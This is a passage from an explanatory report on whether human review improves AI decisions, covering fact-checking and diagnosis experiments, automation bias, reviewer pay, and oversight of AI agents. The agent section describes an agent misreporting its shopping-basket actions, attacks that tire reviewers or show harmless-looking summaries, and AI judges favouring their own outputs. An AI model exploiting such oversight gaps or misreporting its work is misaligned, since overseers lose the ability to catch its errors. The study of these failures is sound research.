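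The criticism by Berger and colleagues weakens the claim that people inevitably make a good AI worse. It helps firms less, because many workplaces resemble the experiments they criticise. A reviewer who approves a report with a wrong figure may never hear about it. A firm could provide feedback by auditing a sample of decisions and showing reviewers the results, but that adds to the cost of review.

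In three studies with decision-by-decision data, participants learned to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, as long as they had informative signals to learn from. But a reviewer who always follows the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI, so the firm gains nothing by paying them. To improve on the AI's decisions, a reviewer has to learn which cases it gets wrong.

### The fact-checking experiment

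In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured where people improve on AI decisions and gave participants the feedback that most earlier experiments lacked.

The participants were 1,501 US adults recruited through Prolific in July 2024. Each judged 30 statements drawn from a database of about 42,000, which annotators had written from Wikipedia articles and labelled true or false. About 65 percent were true. For each statement, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability. An answer above 50 percent counted as a verdict of "true". Participants earned 35 cents for each correct verdict and a better chance of winning $20 for accurate probabilities. They saw the right answer after each statement.

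The AI was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its estimates, so that about 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true. The AI's accuracy on its own follows from these estimates. If it gives a statement probability x of being true, its best guess is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For example, it is right 90 percent of the time on statements it rates 90 or 10 percent likely to be true, and half the time on those it rates 50 percent.

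On average, participants with the AI's advice were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 percent. These averages combine two opposite effects, depending on the AI's rating. People beat the AI only when its rating was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI's rating favored neither answer, people were right 62 percent of the time and the AI 50 percent. At 0.57, people were right about 64 percent of the time and the AI 57 percent. But at 0.81, people were right about 79 percent of the time, and would have been right 81 percent of the time if they had copied the AI.

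A rational participant would never do worse than the AI, because anyone with nothing to add could copy its answer. These participants trusted their own judgement too much to do that, even though they knew the AI's ratings were calibrated.

Given the accuracy curve, the best policy is selective automation. The AI's answer should take effect without review when its confidence is high, and a person should decide when it is low. A calibrated confidence rating is one way for a firm to tell hard cases from routine ones in advance, as it had to in the invoice example.

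In September 2024 Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on new participants. People who judged every statement themselves were right 68.9 percent of the time without AI advice and 72.3 percent with it. The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent, so letting people decide every case, even with advice, was less accurate than using the AI alone. Selective automation did best, at 74.9 percent, and cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

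In this task, nearly all of that gain came from people taking over the cases that the AI couldn't settle, rather than from people and AI working together on the same case. When people judged the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's rating, their accuracy was 74.7 percent, statistically indistinguishable from 74.9 percent. A statistical rule that combined the AI's rating and the person's own estimate as well as possible would have reached only 75.3 percent.

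### The same experiment with a stronger model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. They had the newer model rate 5,000 of the statements and, rather than rerun the experiment, assumed that people would respond to a given rating as they had in 2024. The table gives predictions for both models on those 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the measured ones.

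| Model | AI alone | People decide every case with AI advice | Best mix | Cases sent to people in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Having a person review every case did roughly no harm with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.6 Sol, having people decide every case would raise the error rate from 13.6 to 17 percent, an increase of a quarter. The best mix of human and AI decisions still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but it is less than half a percentage point more accurate than the AI alone, or roughly one extra correct answer for every 40 statements that people check. Participants spent 47 seconds on an average statement in the first stage, so at that pace each extra correct answer would take about half an hour of work.

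These predictions assume that people do equally well on a statement rated 0.5 whichever model rated it. They may therefore overestimate how well people would do with a stronger model. GPT-4o was often unsure about facts that anyone could look up, but if a stronger model is still unsure after a web search, the statement is probably harder for a person with Google too. Professional fact-checkers, however, might do much better than the participants, who were members of the public and spent under a minute on most statements. Professionals may also make different mistakes. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other co-authors, radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight but did not overrate their own judgement.

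Some of the database's labels are wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels and only 8 were real. If that proportion holds, the model's true error rate is closer to 5 percent than to 13.6, though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Faulty labels would also have made some human mistakes look like improvements, when a person overruled a correct answer and happened to match the label. With labels this unreliable, a predicted gain of less than half a point is too small to trust, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people would still improve the newer model's accuracy. Label errors are less likely to explain the 3.4-point loss from having people decide every case.

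### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

Some of the most striking results come from medicine. In the best-known argument based on them, an opinion piece published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors say that for five kinds of mental work, including taking a history, diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. In a passage that Medical Economics quotes, they predict that a human in the loop "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

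In the most relevant experiment the article cites, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92 percent for its diagnostic reasoning on real patients' cases, while doctors who used GPT-4 reached 76 percent, according to epocrates' synopsis for clinicians, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The doctors lost most of the advantage of an assistant that could reason better than they did. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis for tasks where the AI is stronger.

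Many of the other figures in the article compare AI with doctors who weren't using it. For example, ChatGPT o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset. A gap this large makes it more likely that a doctor's changes would do harm, but it doesn't measure what happens when the doctor sees the AI's answer. Checking a diagnosis can be easier than finding it. A doctor who would not have thought of a rare disease may recognise that it fits once the AI suggests it, or notice that it contradicts a test result.

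Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. As epocrates points out, nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. A written case contains only information that someone has already selected and summarised, while a doctor at a bedside can gather more. A reviewer with information the AI lacks is much better placed to catch its errors than one who rereads the same text.

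The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients may well feel that way, but this is mainly an objection to the argument's fourth step, that nobody wants anything else from the human, and it doesn't show that doctors catch more errors than they introduce.

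In a larger study, published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft researchers tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses before choosing one. 박 (2026) gives the main results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site inews24. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors were right 22 percent of the time without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and web searches. On cases based on US emergency department records, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

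This study compares AI with doctors but does not test doctors overseeing AI, so it doesn't show whether a hospital should have someone review the system's diagnoses. The choice of doctors also exaggerates the practical gap on the hardest cases. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that specialists or teams from several departments would normally handle these cases in a hospital. The report also attributes much of the system's performance to the underlying models, with the best results coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

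The simulation also did not show whether patients would fare better, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To provide evidence about oversight, such a study would need to record the system's diagnosis, the doctor's decision after seeing it, and which was right.

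### Judging independently and settling disagreements

In most of these experiments, the person saw the AI's answer before deciding. An alternative is to have the person and the AI judge each case independently, and to call in someone else only if they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study the simplest version in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, which has the same lead author as the reanalysis. In their version, one person and an AI judge the case, and a second person breaks any tie.

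Under this rule, two people have to disagree with the AI to overrule it. If each person is right with probability h and everyone's errors are independent, they correct an AI error when both are right, with probability h², and overturn a correct answer when both are wrong, with probability (1 − h)². People who are 80 percent accurate would correct 64 percent of the AI's errors and overturn 4 percent of its right answers. An AI that is 90 percent accurate alone would reach 92.8 percent with this check. The second person would be needed in 26 percent of cases, so each decision would take 1.26 human judgements on average.

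The procedure beats the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is below a certain level. That level is about 94 percent when the people are 80 percent accurate, and about 84 percent when they are 70 percent accurate.

Human errors are rarely independent, though. Two dermatologists with similar training may both miss the same unusual melanoma. Suppose two people who are each 80 percent accurate are both wrong in 10 percent of cases instead of 4, and both right in 70 percent. They now correct more of the AI's errors but also change far more of its correct answers to wrong ones, so their check lowers accuracy from the AI's 90 percent to 88 percent.

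Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid procedure on real judgements from six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. They compared it with a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. The hybrid procedure was more accurate in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even on the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than people. In five of the six datasets, people's judgements matched each other's more closely than they matched the AI's, which reduces the value of a second human opinion.

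Independent judgement stops the AI's answer from swaying the first reviewer, but it can't make that reviewer better informed. It also takes more labour than selective automation, because at least one person has to judge every case from scratch. It is most useful where pairs or groups already make each decision. European guidelines, for instance, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and Berger and colleagues suggest replacing one of the two readings with an AI's. That would keep a human involved in every final decision while saving much of the second reader's time. For a firm that cares only about accuracy and already has an AI more accurate than its staff, the results from the six datasets support using the AI alone.

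## Why human reviewers miss errors

The invoice example assumed that a reviewer catches 70 percent of errors. To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice that an output might be wrong, investigate it, correctly judge that it is wrong, and override the machine. A reviewer who succeeds at each of these four stages 90 percent of the time catches only about 66 percent of errors (0.9⁴). Reviewers fail at each stage for different reasons, so a remedy for one stage may not help with the others.

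### Watching for rare failures

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the difficulty of noticing rare failures in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated normal operation and left a person to watch for trouble. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this part of the job, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

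Firms often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator then can't retrace the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the firm chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for rejecting the computer's answer.

Bainbridge recommended building automatic systems that fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Language models' errors are often just as hard to notice, since an invented figure looks just like a real one.

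In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better.

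This research programme distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid didn't flag a problem. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradict it. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, from the same programme, compared identical events with and without an aid and traced omission errors to the aid itself rather than to general complacency. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly but harmed it when it failed, and firms pay reviewers to catch those failures.

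In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Knowing about the bias may help someone question a recommendation, but it doesn't help them notice that a warning is missing.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether holding professional pilots accountable made them more careful in a simulator, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, which suggests that reviewers' own accounts of whether they checked are unreliable.

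### A trial with a failing heart-sound AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting steadily worse. Each of 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that it was right 90 percent of the time for the first ten recordings, 60 percent for the second ten, 50 percent for the third ten and never for the last ten.

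In the first block, participants were right 81 percent of the time and would have done better by copying the AI. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have reversed at least 9.5 percent of its correct recommendations. In the last block, they were right 58 percent of the time, so they accepted 42 percent of the wrong recommendations.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This is a common proposal for preventing automation bias, because it makes reviewers examine the evidence before the AI's answer can sway them. It did not improve overall accuracy. In the final block, the participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first.

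The judge-first group's initial classifications did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. Participants could still judge the recordings, but they failed to override the AI, often giving up a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Even so, their confidence in their initial answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

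Only 6 of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

The trial was small and artificial. Participants knew almost nothing about each patient and never learned the right answers. The blocks always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. It is therefore unclear how much of the final drop came from the AI's advice. Real systems may also fail more subtly, which would make the decline harder to notice.

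A sampling audit would have exposed this decline quickly. A system that is 96 percent accurate would make four or more errors in fewer than 1 in 2,000 sets of ten cases. Anyone who compared the second block's ten recommendations with the true diagnoses would therefore have had strong grounds for stopping the system. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, should share the job of detecting malfunctions.

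### What it costs to motivate a reviewer

A careful check takes effort, and a firm often can't tell whether a reviewer has made one. Suppose checking a case costs the reviewer effort worth e, and the firm pays a bonus B whenever the outcome is correct. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a careful check catches a share d of its errors. A reviewer who approves the output unread earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability to 1 − p + p·d, so it increases expected pay by B·p·d. The reviewer has a financial reason to check only if

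B ≥ e/(p·d)

If a check takes $1 worth of effort and catches 70 percent of errors, the bonus must be at least $14 when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time. The minimum rises to $143 at an error rate of 1 percent and $1,429 at 0.1 percent. The firm would pay the bonus on nearly every case, because the AI is usually right even without a check. At a 1 percent error rate, the firm would spend about $142 per case to get $1 worth of effort, which in the invoice example would prevent only about $14 of losses.

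Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary of their work in the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, a firm may respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A firm could rationally choose any of these even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

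More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on how accurate the finished work is, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds even if the firm pays for accuracy over a whole batch or spot-checks a random sample.

The proof depends on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. Suppose the firm instead fined the reviewer e/(p·d) for each wrong outcome. A reviewer who checked every case would expect to lose only e·(1 − d)/d, or 43 cents per case, however rare the errors were. The firm could cover both the effort and the expected fines with $1.43 per case. But if the AI were wrong 0.1 percent of the time, a single missed error would cost the reviewer $1,429, and few people would take such a job. For doctors or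 auditors, the risk of losing a job or a licence works somewhat like a large fine, so the bonus formula probably overstates the problem for them, although the threat works only if someone eventually discovers the error.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch planted errors. The firm replaces a random share of the AI's outputs with wrong ones and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5 percent of cases contain a planted error and the reviewer corrects 70 percent of these errors, the bonus must be at least $1/(0.05 × 0.7), or about $29. The firm pays it on 3.5 percent of cases, so the average cost is $1 per case. That cost stays the same however reliable the AI becomes, because the reviewer's incentive depends on how often the firm plants errors.

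Planting errors for reviewers to catch takes work, because someone has to prepare convincing ones and remove any that the reviewer misses before they take effect. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker for reviewers, whose job calls for some distrust, but reviewers who expect planted errors may also change more correct outputs, which the break-even rule counts against review.

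The firm can also estimate d from planted errors, provided they resemble real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, suggests testing this by dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones. If a reviewer misses 30 percent of planted errors but 60 percent of real ones, the ratio is 2, and the test with planted errors understates the reviewer's real miss rate by half. To find the miss rate on real errors, the firm has to audit a sample more thoroughly.

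Yin and colleagues tested their payment scheme mathematically and in simulations, but not on people. The simulated workers respond to incentives exactly as the theory assumes.

A cheaper remedy is to tell reviewers where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, and reviewers can recognise the tenth of cases that contains all its errors. The error rate in that tenth is 10 percent, so the necessary bonus falls from $143 to $14. The firm also pays it on only a tenth as many cases, so the total cost falls about a hundredfold. Bastani and Cachon likewise conclude that firms gain from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

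There is more theory than evidence about how real reviewers respond to better AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) derives the same free-riding effect in a separate model, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. In an experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. According to a popular account quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Collins questions that reading, so the experiment only weakly supports the paradox.

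### Rational workers who stop checking

In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker may not check AI output at all, even though the worker has no psychological bias and is personally affected by the result. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and prefers less effort. After delegating a task to AI, the worker decides how carefully to check the output, and redoes the task by hand if the check reveals an error.

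In the model's main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker, so delegating a task without checking the result lowers its expected value by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units but saves the effort of doing it. A worker who is very poor at checking therefore does every task by hand if each takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, and delegates every task without checking if each takes slightly more. The change is abrupt because the tasks in the model are alike, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

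The firm has more at stake than the worker. The difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the firm, and it bears only 30 percent of the worker's effort cost. When the worker switches to the AI, the firm loses 2.6 units per task from worse results and saves 0.42 units in effort costs.

Workers who delegate cut back on checking more gradually. They put less effort into it as it becomes less productive, and none once its productivity falls below a threshold. That threshold is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, like the necessary bonus in the contracting problem. If the AI's success rate rose from 65 to 95 percent, its error rate would fall from 35 to 5 percent, and the first moment of checking would have to be seven times as productive to be worth the effort.

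A better AI can therefore lower the quality of a firm's work, because workers may be tempted to give it tasks they used to do themselves and not read the output. In this model, that can happen only while the AI is less accurate than the worker. Once the AI is at least as accurate, the firm is better off than when the worker did the task, even if nobody reads the output, though a careful check might improve the work further.

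Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and spent about a third less time. The model implies that the clinician detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors, but corrected only about 4 percent because redoing a case by hand often failed too. Both estimates depend on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with its help.

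If a firm can observe checking, it can reward workers directly for doing it. In the model, this reward leads a wider range of workers to check. In practice a firm can record how long a reviewer keeps a document open or how many sources they consult, but a reviewer can do both without thinking about the content.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, such as opening files, running code or filling a shopping basket. Many agents ask the user's permission before a consequential action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that repeated requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also argues that agents generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them, so even conscientious users take shortcuts. Experienced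 software developers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

A tired reviewer may also affect how the agent behaves in future. If its developer treats approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, a quick approval counts as much as a careful one. Training could then favour confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this potential feedback loop but don't measure it. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' inattention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

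One remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals. A reviewer who spends an hour a day on 240 requests has 15 seconds for each. If the agent passed on only the riskiest tenth, the reviewer would have two and a half minutes for each. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and the Singapore Consensus reports that major agent platforms are moving towards graduated oversight. Selective review worked in the fact-checking experiment, but the AI's confidence ratings in that experiment were calibrated. An agent that mistakes a destructive action for a routine one would carry it out without asking.

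A different remedy is to show the reviewer better information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The first study tested the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In 10 of 12 attempts, users working with the agent got the wrong answer for how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant, ordering food, believed the agent's report that it had added three items to the basket when it had added only two.

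The second study compared three new displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Reasonable steps can still contain a wrong number, and a display that emphasises the steps may make the number look more trustworthy.

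In the third study, researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were (by 0.85 standard deviations). The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But a firm that judged the new display by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have overestimated its value.

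People who mostly review work can also lose the skills they need to judge it. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use and that rarely used knowledge is harder to recall. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may therefore have become inexperienced by the time it fails, when the job demands more skill than usual. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens to people who oversee AI, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence includes studies of reduced critical thinking among AI users, developers' reports of losing touch with their own code, and an early experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This evidence is suggestive, but none of it measures whether reviewers catch fewer errors after a year of reviewing. An observational study of endoscopists, cited by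 Schlicker and colleagues, comes closer because it concerns doctors' own diagnostic skills after they have become used to AI.

The usual proposal is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. In the invoice example, having a reviewer prepare one invoice in 20 by hand, at $40 each, would raise the average cost of human work from $10 to $11.50 per invoice, and the break-even error rate from 0.73 to 0.84 percent. The practice is cheap if it prevents a large fall in the detection rate, but neither paper tests whether it does. Judging each case before seeing the AI's answer didn't help participants in the heart-sound trial catch errors, but Schlicker and colleagues note that it might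 preserve their diagnostic skills.

### Dropping the review or redesigning it

This evidence could be read as a reason for firms to stop paying for human checks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives a medical version of this argument, in which a human reviewer adds "noise rather than signal" if an AI consistently outperforms doctors at a task.

Critics described in the article add that doctors often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this argument, and so do the results of attempts to improve human review. Adding a second person, holding reviewers accountable, having them judge first and redesigning the display all failed to make them clearly more accurate.

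The other reading is that organisations have designed the job badly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary arguing that, for oversight to be useful, reviewers must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them, and be able to intervene in practice. Many reviewers lack at least one of these. Participants in the heart-sound trial could overrule the AI freely, but their knowledge of its accuracy was badly out of date. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

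Redesigning human review could plausibly help, but most of the proposed changes are untested. Experiments directly support selective review, and training reduced one kind of error in the flight simulator. Paying reviewers for catching planted errors, rotating them and having them practise without AI may also work, but a firm that keeps case-by-case checking because of these measures is relying on a prediction. It can test that prediction by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch before and after it introduces them.

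A hospital that drops case-by-case checks can still audit the AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal to test medical AI with minimal clinician involvement before approval, then have experts audit random samples once it is in use. A few dozen verified cases can reveal a decline in the AI's performance that most individual doctors would miss. But audits don't protect patients outside the sample, so the proposal depends on the AI being accurate enough to use unchecked.

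In the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, participants who checked the AI's classifications did better than the AI alone, but worse than participants who classified the recordings without it. A hospital whose doctors do better without the AI should switch it off and have them classify the recordings themselves.

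## Whether AI can do the checking as well

A firm with an unreliable human reviewer can also hand the reviewing to software. Checking is a task too, so the four-step argument applies to it again. If a machine can check the work, the machine's mistakes do little harm, having a person check the machine wouldn't be worth the expense, and nobody wants a human signature, then the firm doesn't need a human checker either. This is the strongest objection to the case for human oversight, because every weakness of human reviewers supports it.

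Automated checkers can already find serious errors. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The contest rules banned human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

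### Where the repetition stops

Cost sets one limit on how many checkers a firm needs. Suppose 5 percent of the invoices in the earlier example are wrong and an AI checker catches 90 percent of the errors. That leaves 0.5 percent wrong, which is below the 0.73 percent at which a $10 human review breaks even, so adding the review would cost more than it saves. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to catch, so a person would probably find fewer than 70 percent of them.

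A second AI check might cost 10 cents. If it caught 70 percent of the remaining errors and raised no false alarms, it would pay for itself at any error rate above about 0.007 percent. A firm could keep adding checks until the remaining errors cost less than the next check.

A firm that uses AI to check work needs to know how accurate its checkers are. To measure what share of errors a checker catches, someone must compare its verdicts with correct answers from another source. If another AI supplies those answers, the firm needs to know how accurate that AI is too. This continues until the answers come from something other than another opinion, such as a bank balance, a biopsy, a rule of logic, or the wishes of the person who ordered the work.

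Those wishes matter because checking work against a stated standard is different from deciding what the standard should be. Software can check that an invoice's total equals the sum of its lines and that each price matches the contract, but it is up to the firm to decide whether a loyal customer who ordered a day late should still get the discount. Ghanem argues that even when machines build and test software, people keep authority over the specification, accountability for the result, and the power to halt the system as a last resort.

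AI can also help with the specification by drafting a discount policy, finding gaps in it, and predicting what the manager would choose. The prediction is right only if it matches what the manager wants, which is a sound reason to keep a person involved. But this leaves people little work, since a manager can set a policy once and software can apply it to a million invoices.

### When checking is easier than doing

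Automated checking works best where work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. Computer scientists study this gap through the P versus NP problem. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes the problem as asking whether a computer can efficiently compute everything it can efficiently verify. Most researchers believe the answer is no, though nobody has proved it.

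Checking is easier than doing the work only where there is a quick test, and much office work has none. A checker can trace every figure in a long market report to its source and still not notice that the report leaves out the most important competitor. To find omissions, the checker has to repeat much of the research.

Forecasts are even harder to check. Nobody can check a prediction about next year's sales until next year, and one result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose a firm wants to know whether a new system gets 75 percent of yes-or-no forecasts right, or only the 70 percent its old one managed. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 640 forecasts with known outcomes for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At ten one-year forecasts a month, making that many and waiting for the last outcomes would take more than six years, and the firm would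 probably have replaced the system by then.

The same problem affects pension advice, hiring and other decisions whose results appear only years later. Without a quick test, a checker can do little more than make the decision again and compare answers. The second opinion is about as likely to be wrong as the first, and it helps only if it is wrong in different cases.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

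Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of errors and another misses a share m₂. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error with probability m₁ × m₂. If their misses have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the probability is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the probability that both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often they miss the same error than they would by chance. If each checker misses 10 percent of errors, the square root is 0.09, which gives the results below.

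| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checkers miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many errors get past both checkers as would if the checkers missed errors independently. If 5 percent of invoices are wrong and each uncaught error costs $2,000, the average loss after both checks is $5.50 per invoice instead of $1.

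Checkers can miss the same errors even if they don't communicate or resemble each other. Suppose a fifth of errors are subtle, and each checker misses 42 percent of those but only 2 percent of the obvious ones. Each checker then misses 10 percent overall. If their misses were unrelated, 1 percent of errors would get past both. But even if they work independently on every case, 3.6 percent do, because the subtle errors are hard for both. Ghanem traces this reasoning to the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Knight and Leveson later confirmed it with 27 programs that people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

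Language models have more in common than programmers who work separately, because they learn from much of the same text. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers have to look at the questions they get wrong. According to Ghanem's review, Goel and colleagues measured how often models agree on mistakes, after allowing for chance, and found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. Two studies from 2026 repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and also found that many failures coincided. An analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models found security flaws in at least 62 percent of them, and the models made broadly the same errors.

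Panickssery and colleagues, whom Ghanem also cites, found that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own outputs. A firm that uses a model to grade its own report may therefore get a verdict that is biased as well as redundant. *Balancing speed and safety*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises against letting an agent review code it wrote. Starting a fresh session helps, but two sessions of the same model can miss the same errors, so AWS recommends using a different model where practical.

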